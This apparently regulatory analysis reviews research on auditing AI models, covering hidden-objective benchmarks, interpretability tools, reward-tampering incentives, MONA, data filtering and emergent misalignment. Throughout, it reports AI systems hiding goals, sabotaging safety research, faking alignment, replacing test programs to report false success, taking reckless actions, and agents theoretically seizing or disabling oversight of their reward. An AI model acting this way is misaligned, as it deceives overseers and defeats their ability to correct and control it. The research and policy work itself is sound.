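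In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective they had deliberately trained into a model. They trained the model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to exploit these biases while hiding that it did so. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

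The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, whereas the fourth could only send the model messages. The result therefore does not show how much inspection of internals contributed to their success. The data was an unusually good clue because Marks and colleagues had implanted the objective partly through documents that described the biases. A team could find much of the answer by searching the data, which would rarely be possible with a fault that arose by accident.

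Later work suggests that internals can sometimes be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents using their method could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The Jacobian lens also listed "reward" and "bias" when the model from the 2025 audit answered ordinary questions such as 17 times 23, and listed neither word for a clean version. But the researchers using the lens already knew to look for those two words. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among unremarkable entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

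One planted fault is too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training.

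An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any guess correct.

| Tool given to the agent, in addition to chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied openings of raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
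| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words that the model's answer must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with five such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. For models that had learned from conversations, with the same weaker training, the difference was less than one percentage point. Against the stronger training, these tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

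Autoencoders did help in one case that suits them, where the agent did not know what to look for. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this about one of these models in only 1 of 16 attempts. An autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI governance and raised the number of successes to 8. But an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, raised it to 14, and two of the tools that use no internals raised it to 15.

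Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tool. When the agent investigated a model that cheats by writing code to fit specific tests, the autoencoder returned entries about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have used the same evidence better. The attempt to make models more honest failed because they often confessed to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

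Even the best result, 58%, is well below what a legal test would need, and the conditions were generous. A regulator could not accuse a firm of ten things and count one correct accusation as a success. Every one of the 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would find fault with a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that such narrowly trained faults may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally.

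Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. An examiner therefore cannot apply an error rate measured on one kind of training to a model trained differently, and would need to know how the developer trained a model before deciding how much to trust a clean result.

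### What inspection added before a release

Developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a report published with a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says it "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and autoencoders as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who took part in that work, report that their method revealed cases where the model internally classified a situation as a test but its output did not show this. Developers can use such findings before a release to identify which good test results to discount.

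*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's methods for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists autoencoder entries with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation". In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the internals indicates that the model is aware during these actions that they are transgressive. A developer would want to know this, since teaching a model what is forbidden will not help much if it already knows. But Anthropic bases its overall comparison of Mythos 5 with earlier models on behavioural tests, and the internal evidence mostly helps to explain the results.

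Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards this kind of work. The team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change.

Lindsey's reasons also support inspection. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning may miss more. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. If this continues, inspection could become more valuable even if it gets no more accurate, because monitoring written reasoning, the main alternative, would be getting worse.

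The wider field is cautious about what interpretability can offer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the research to assess whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is not clear that current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat interpretability as one method among many, propose a common framework for evaluating its claims, and list false confidence from partial understanding among its risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effects and limits that researchers understand poorly.

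### Access for outside auditors

Most of the evidence so far comes from developers examining their own models. Stephen Casper and co-authors argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than the ability to send messages to a model. Access to the weights lets them attack the model more effectively, study its internals, and train it further to see what emerges. Access to the developer's code, data and internal test results lets them examine how the developer made the model and choose better tests.

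The best tools in AuditBench did not use internals, but they needed more access than an ordinary chat window allows. The auditor had to control the raw text that the model receives or write the beginning of its answer. The agent with ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The benchmark also didn't test further training, one of the main uses that Casper and co-authors have in mind for access to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 exercise in which auditors without access to internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

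The case for giving auditors access is therefore stronger than the case for a test of internals. An auditor who finds a fault by any method can usually demonstrate it by making the model misbehave, and a regulator can act on that demonstration without having to accept the auditor's method.

### The methods as legal tests

A legal test must measure a defined property, have a known error rate, produce agreement between examiners and remain somewhat reliable when firms prepare for it. None of the methods meets all four requirements.

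| Method | Defined property | Known error rate | Agreement between examiners | Resistance to preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Yes, through labelled examples | Measurable on known cases, uncertain on new models | Likely, if all use the same probe and cut-off | Weak if developers can train against the probe |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weak, since people add labels afterwards | 9% of features recovered in an artificial test | Doubtful, since different teams have mapped the same model differently | Unknown |
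| Attribution graphs | No, they explain single answers | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts, by the researchers' own judgement | Doubtful, given Mahale's results for circuits | Unknown |
| Activity put into words | Partial, since someone must interpret the words | Clear separation on a few planted faults, unknown elsewhere | Likely for the lens's word list, less so for its meaning | Weak, since training can change the words |

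Probes come closest to supporting a legal test of internals, and a regulator could make some use of them now. It could require developers to run probes on tool-using agents, recheck a random sample of what the probes pass, and report how many problems they find in that sample. This monitoring rule would produce the error rates that a legal test currently lacks.

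## What can be inferred from the training objective alone?

A regulator can study what a model's training rewards even if nobody can understand the network's internals. If training rewards cheating more than honest work, it will reinforce cheating whenever the model tries it. Similarly, bank supervisors can object to a commission for selling unsuitable loans without knowing whether any particular employee will sell them.

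*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna made this reasoning precise for AI. They used causal diagrams to work out when an RL agent has an incentive to tamper with the process that produces its reward, and they identified designs that remove the incentive. In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards.

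### Return and time horizon

An action can affect rewards that arrive much later. RL algorithms therefore reinforce an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with less weight on distant ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety organisation, gives the standard formula:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γ* · *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*² · *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

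Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Only the immediate reward counts if *γ* is 0, and every reward until the end of the episode counts equally if it is 1. For values in between, the weights over an endless episode add up to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly how many steps matter. This is 10 steps when *γ* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

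The time horizon is how far ahead rewards still count. It depends on the discount factor and the length of the episode, and a developer can specify both before training starts. However, an episode may be longer than it looks. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so if a developer gives one score for work spread over several conversations, those conversations all belong to the same episode. A regulator who read that a coding agent could make up to 80 tool calls would still need to ask whether its reward depended on anything beyond those calls.

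### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 1 per step. Tampering with the scoring earns nothing for the first 10 steps, while the agent sets it up, and 1.2 per step after that. With no discounting, tampering pays over an episode of *H* steps when

1.2 · (*H* − 10) > *H*

which is true when *H* is greater than 60.

| Steps in the episode | Reward for honest work | Reward for tampering |
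|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,188 |

An agent trained on 50-step episodes does better by working honestly, while one trained on 1,000-step episodes does better by tampering, as long as more than 60 steps remain when it starts. If the training algorithm reinforces each step only for its own immediate reward, tampering never increases the return, however long the agent runs, because the return excludes the later gain. A trick that fooled the scorer within a single step would still be reinforced.

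The discount factor can matter as much as the episode length. In a very long episode, tampering increases the discounted return when 1.2 · *γ*¹⁰ is greater than 1, so *γ* has to be above about 0.982. Two developers could train on equally long episodes and create opposite incentives because one set *γ* to 0.98 and the other to 0.99.

A 60-step limit would also not stay safe for long. If a more capable agent needed only one step to set up the tampering, tampering would be worthwhile in any episode longer than 6 steps. The regulator would have to estimate how quickly a model could tamper and how much it would gain, neither of which is in the training record.

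Oversight changes the result too. Suppose there is a chance *p* that someone notices the tampering during the set-up and cuts off all further reward. The expected reward for tampering is then 1.2 · (1 − *p*) · (*H* − 10), and if *p* is at least one in six, tampering earns less than not tampering, however long the horizon. But an agent with a long horizon would also gain by making *p* smaller, for instance by disabling the monitor. A modest penalty for tampering can have a similar effect to oversight. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a small simulated agent solved its task in 1 of 20 training runs when tampering carried no penalty and in all 20 when the penalty was 0.1.

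The reward for the coding agent in Zhang and colleagues' study is different because it is at most 1 per task. Faking a pass gains nothing on a task the agent would certainly solve. But if the agent solves a task only a quarter of the time, any trick that works more often than that has a higher expected reward.

### Why a very capable agent might tamper

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, such as rewards. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. According to the paper, no observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

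Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit everything that has happened so far.

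The agent could test this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would rule out the explanation the designers intended. The designers might try to prevent this by showing the agent such sheets themselves and pressing a button to mark them as false. But the agent could then conclude that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button, which fits all the evidence.

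Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument. Most of them have known exceptions:

| Assumption about the agent | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do | Systems with a narrow task that they can do by habit |
| It plans rationally and gathers information that is worth the cost | Agents deliberately designed to plan otherwise (Cohen has designed one in theory) |
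| It does not start out almost certain of the explanation its designers intended | Chess programs |
| It can test its hypotheses cheaply | Agents with a very short horizon |
| Some actions open to it would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents in a sealed environment |
| It can beat less capable opponents, including people | Agents no more capable than people |

If all six assumptions hold, Cohen expects the agent to run the test and then seize control of the camera. Minor tampering would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. To maximise its long-run reward, the agent would make sure nobody could ever interfere, and it could always use more resources to make interference a little less likely. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The argument covers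 only agents that meet the assumptions and leaves open whether developers will build them, but in the podcast interview Cohen called this outcome likely in practice.

The argument depends most on the third assumption. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving the planet Earth and a computer that evaluates chess games, so the program would never test the second explanation. But an agent that must understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of the concepts it needs to consider tampering, so the explanation that involves tampering is hardly more complicated than the intended one.

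A regulator can learn about the fourth and fifth assumptions from the training procedure, which sets the horizon and the actions available during training. The third assumption is about how readily the network adopts one explanation over another. A regulator can't look this up in the training records, and the breadth of the tasks gives a rough indication at best. So although the argument is meant to avoid inspecting the network, its most important assumption depends on something inside it.

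### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, the objective compares the model's output with an existing record. When a model predicts the next word of a 1946 newspaper article, its prediction can't change what the newspaper printed. The objective doesn't reward the later effects of a prediction, so it gives the model no incentive to influence the world.

In an interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen said we would be in much better shape if developers kept to imitation learners. He accepts that predicting human text well may take superhuman ability. But a model that imitates a person writing an essay will use that ability to produce roughly the essay the person would have written. That essay will advance any given goal about as well as the person could.

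This reassurance can fail in two ways. Recordings of humans include people who lie and people who pursue long-term plans, and a good imitator can reproduce both. Developers can also retrain an imitator towards another objective, which Cohen thinks might release abilities that imitation had left unused. He called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" that is technically a reinforcement learner but gets most of its strength from imitating text. Most developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, so a regulator would need to know every stage of training, not just the first, to classify a model.

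### Cohen's boxed agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a way to keep RL while removing the incentive to seek power. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room.

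At step *j* of an episode whose last step is *m* − 1, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

*V* = E[*r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁]

where E means the average the agent expects. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has already given every reward in the sum. Controlling the outside world would therefore add nothing to *V*, even for an agent that knew exactly how to take control.

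BoMAI tries to maximize reward only in the current episode, but it learns from all its earlier ones. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this happens more often when the agent estimates that it would learn a lot from it. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor while relying on the mentor less and less.

Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The safety result describes BoMAI's long-run behavior and requires a formal assumption. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. They hope practical systems could copy the design after further analysis.

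The agent must also be unable to change when the episode ends. Cohen points out that an agent maximising reward over the next hour might benefit from breaking the clock that ends the hour. In the invented example, an agent has no reason to tamper during a 50-step episode, but it does if it can extend the episode to 100 steps, because tampering would then earn it 108 in reward.

BoMAI could still flatter or manipulate the operator to get a higher reward. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because the agent gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving. The greater obstacle is commercial, because one person has to understand the agent's output before anyone can use it. Cohen concedes that such an agent could not deal with the economy at high speed. A firm that wants an agent to handle its email or run its servers would lose most of what it wanted.

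### Does a model pursue what its training rewards?

The incentive argument tends to assume that a model trained on a reward will come to pursue it. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He does not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents whose main goal is reward.

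His reason is how training uses the reward. In the simplest versions of the methods he discusses, called policy-gradient methods, the training algorithm replaces each weight *w* with

*w* + *η* · *G* · ∂log *π*(*a*)/∂*w*

where *η* is the step size, *G* is the return and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took. The return determines how strongly training reinforces the action, but it is not part of the network. A developer can delete the scoring code after training and the model will run as before. Training has shaped the weights, but what the resulting model tries to achieve is a separate question.

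Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish at the time, so training strengthens whatever makes it notice rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the reinforcement. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision made for the sake of the button. A robot that cared about clean rooms would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly might turn the robot into one that no longer cleaned.

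The goal a model learns can differ from the objective it was trained on. In a video game where the player earns points for reaching a star that is always on the right, a model that pursues the star, one that heads right and one that pursues points will all get the same score. They behave differently only when the star moves, or when there is a way to get points without reaching it.

Planning ahead does not remove the difference between the training reward and what an agent pursues. As *Reward Function Design* explains, many agents judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, because they cannot check the real reward until they have acted. Training brings the estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, which an agent that makes inventive plans will often encounter.

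Turner disputes the argument that training should produce models that want reward because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as picking up rubbish when that is the rewarded task.

Turner also rejects arguments based on theorems that some RL algorithms eventually find the best possible policy. The theorems require an agent to explore far more thoroughly than it could in the real world, where trying every action would quickly destroy it. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like AIXI.

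### Replies to Turner

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that some tasks require a model to track a signal of success. If an agent must master a series of unfamiliar video games, it can do well only by treating something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. The agent could interfere with the physical process that produces this observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it.

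Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about words. Where someone else says that a program just wants to win at chess, he would say that the program is almost certain that reward comes from winning. Turner's clean-room robot would then be an agent for which the third assumption fails. Cohen and Turner agree about what such a robot would do but disagree about how often training will produce one.

Cohen says evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. But an RL algorithm with a model of the world can train on imagined situations that have never occurred, and correct a goal that would fail to earn reward in them. Evolution is therefore a weaker guide to future training methods, though it still shows that selecting for something does not guarantee a mind that wants it.

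The choice of method also matters. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. In 2023, Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use an explicit model of the world, although he expects similar conclusions for many others. He suspects the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into searching through possible plans while it runs. Developers know when they build such a search into a system, so a regulator could ask them about it.

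In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a model would have no concept of reward early in RL, so training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But by the time RL begins, language models have already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL alone will not produce it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

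Turner also distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, the kind of reward hacking in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. He says specification gaming is common in advanced models. It can do harm whether or not the model cares about reward, and an analysis of incentives can predict it because the faulty scoring rewards it.

### What the objective does support

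Despite these objections, the incentive argument still holds as a claim about what training pushes a model toward. A regulator can work out whether tampering would get more reward than honest work by looking at the scoring, the time horizon and the available actions, and estimating how much reward the model would lose by tampering. If tampering would get more, and the model stumbles on it during training, the algorithm will make it more likely. Turner accepts this, and he proposes a rule about training for the case of a robot that hits its reward button by accident while exploring. He advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it understands what the button would do.

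Both sides also have reason to watch the range of tasks a model is trained on. Turner allows that training on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen a general habit of seeking reward, because that habit helps with all of them while each specialised skill helps with only one. A comment on *Physics of RL* makes a similar point about RL in diverse environments. The pressure to seek reward is therefore likely to be stronger for a general-purpose agent than for a chess program, and a training record would list the tasks.

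The training objective alone does not identify a particular model's aims. Redwood Research describes several motives that could lead a model to perform well under the same training. The model might aim for reward for the episode, a high return for its current action alone, or being the version the developer deploys. It might also be a "schemer", which behaves well in training only because this helps it achieve some later goal. Or it might have a mix of narrower habits that happen to score well.

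The possibility of a schemer weakens any guarantee based on short episodes. Training on 50-step episodes gives no reward for a plan that takes a year, but a model that already had such a plan could score well on every episode while it waited. Redwood Research suggests that training might gradually remove the extra reasoning this requires, since the model would never need it to earn reward, but this is conjecture. Even a model that wanted only reward for the episode might treat its whole deployment as one long episode. Joe Carlsmith considers it plausible in *Scheming AIs* that even such models would try to seize control of their reward.

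The training objective is therefore better evidence for a rule about a category of training than for a finding about one model. A regulator could restrict long-horizon RL because it rewards tampering and nobody knows how to make the resulting agents reliably safe. Cohen and four co-authors base their legal proposal on this reasoning. But the same evidence would not be enough to show a court that a particular firm's model intended to tamper. Cohen says that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", and that researchers do not yet know which ones or how to make them.

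## How far does the training procedure determine what a model does?

Rules on training can only work if people can foresee how a change in the procedure will change the model. Researchers test this by altering one part of a procedure, keeping the rest the same and measuring the difference. A rule applies before the training run, so a regulator needs both proof that the change had an effect and a way to judge from the plan what the run is likely to produce.

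Researchers have been fairly good at predicting which tricks a reward will encourage and what a model will not know if its training data omit a subject. They have been much worse at predicting how learning something in one kind of task will change a model's behaviour in others.

### Rewarding one step at a time

An RL agent can profit from setting up a trick in one step and using it in a later one, because its return includes the later reward. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that removes this profit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works like this:

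1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
2. An overseer, either a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm adds this approval to the immediate reward and reinforces the action according to the sum. Rewards from later steps do not count.

MONA therefore replaces the full return at step *t* with

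*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's approval. Setting the discount factor to 0 would also remove the later rewards, but the agent would then have no reason to prepare for later steps. The approval rewards preparation, as long as the overseer can see the point of it.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on the researchers' hidden tests. With the same scoring, MONA produced an agent that earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

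The loan model that learned to describe applicants from some countries in more critical language comes from the same study. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The agent trained with ordinary RL scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without it, and changing an applicant's stated nationality made no difference to its decisions.

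Someone who read the training procedure carefully could have predicted the direction of these results. Farquhar and colleagues derive it from the reward structure alone, proving that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The exact form of the cheating would have been harder to predict, since critical language appears nowhere in the loan procedure.

Details in the training record can also mislead. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still hinted at nationality without stating it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it before this training. Anyone who noticed the error in the record would have expected the agent to mention nationality openly.

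MONA limits performance because an agent cannot learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and would increase monitoring first.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. Its effectiveness also depends on how the overseer determines approval. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, the hints about nationality came back. A legal requirement to use MONA would therefore have to specify how long a step may be and what information the overseer may use.

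These experiments were small, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. The two that used language models had only two steps per episode. In a simple grid game with longer episodes, a longer horizon made cheating more likely. But when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so no single limit on the horizon would have suited every version of the game.

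### Leaving a subject out of the data

If a model never reads about a subject, it should know little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on data that included text about such biology and some on data without it.

Their filter searched for terms on a blocklist. The stricter version dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, which they used in the final stage, sent such documents to a small classifier for a further check. All the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

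When the models judged each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than guessing on the dangerous topics. The researchers found no loss in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards did. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

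The researchers predicted this result before training, and a regulator could have done the same from a description of the filter. But the filter controls only what the model learns in training. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used the passage, so a model with web search could look up what the filter had removed. None of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with such passages.

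The researchers also wrongly expected that training the filtered models on false statements about the dangerous topics would make them even more ignorant. It often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess well on the tests.

O'Brien and colleagues also note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it or how they checked the result. A disclosure rule could require these details, which would help a regulator judge what the model learned in training.

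### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A model's conduct is harder to predict than its knowledge. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, to write code with security holes without telling the user. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of examples. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about harming people and taking over the world. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

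Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues' figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team had selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each to complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began to describe how the speaker reacted when someone they trusted betrayed them. A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code wrote that the speaker went after the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so in both runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion weights.

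The length of training made a large difference to whether models misbehaved. In one run on DeepSeek-V3.1, misconduct appeared only after step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task. In all seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misconduct by stopping early, and the models kept between 75% and 100% of what they had learned about the task. Training records normally include the number of steps, but the training plan could not have shown how many were safe. They found that number by testing versions of the model saved during training.

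The subject of the training data is a poor guide to how dangerous the trained model will be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the prompts without changing their content weakened emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misconduct varied less with the subject of the questions than with the kind of task, such as tutoring or criticising someone's work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model, but this repair largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues accounted for differences in answer length.

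Since 2025, regulators have had reason to ask for tests when a fine-tuning plan includes insecure code. But a ban on such data would prohibit many harmless training runs, and changing only the format might produce a model that behaves differently.

### Cheating that spreads, and a prompt that stops it

Betley and colleagues chose bad training examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same kind of misalignment could arise from reinforcement learning in a developer's own training environments. They told a model about ways to cheat the scoring of coding tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents in its training data. They then trained it on Anthropic's production coding tasks, where the tricks worked.

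The model learned to cheat during training, and in separate tests it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and faked agreement with its training. The researchers found three remedies: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and changing the training prompt. In the third, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the other misconduct.

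Three groups have since tried similar experiments on open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, followed Anthropic's set-up closely. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov) used a wider variety of coding tasks and let the models discover the tricks themselves. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests.

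| Study | Models | Did they learn to cheat? | Did misconduct spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Yes | Yes, across all the tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (two sizes), GPT-OSS (two sizes) | Yes with hints in the prompt; only Olmo 3 with documents alone | In some runs, at overall rates up to about 15%, mostly on one test |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Yes | Almost none |
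| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes, though not in every run | Yes |

In all four studies, someone who knew that the scoring could be fooled would have expected cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model even replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Whether cheating leads to worse behavior is much harder to predict, and the published studies may exaggerate the danger. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentions several earlier, unpublished attempts that failed to produce this effect.

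The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models with the changed prompt cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues got their highest average misconduct from a prompt that asked the model to cheat, although they later agreed with a commenter that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and other researchers have found that it only partly protects against reward hacking in RL.

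Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same message through documents. Before RL, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The training seemed to instill this view, since the model's answers favored reward hacking even when challenged in debate. Yet after RL, the model was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents or the changed prompt. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

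The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical opinions, models that learned to reward hack took on those opinions. A regulator comparing a training plan that put the message in the prompt with one that put it in documents would probably have expected similar results. Interviewing the model before RL would have made the plan with documents look even safer.

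A model that tests well after inoculation may still misbehave in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a finding that sentences resembling the training prompt can trigger misconduct even when they mean the opposite.

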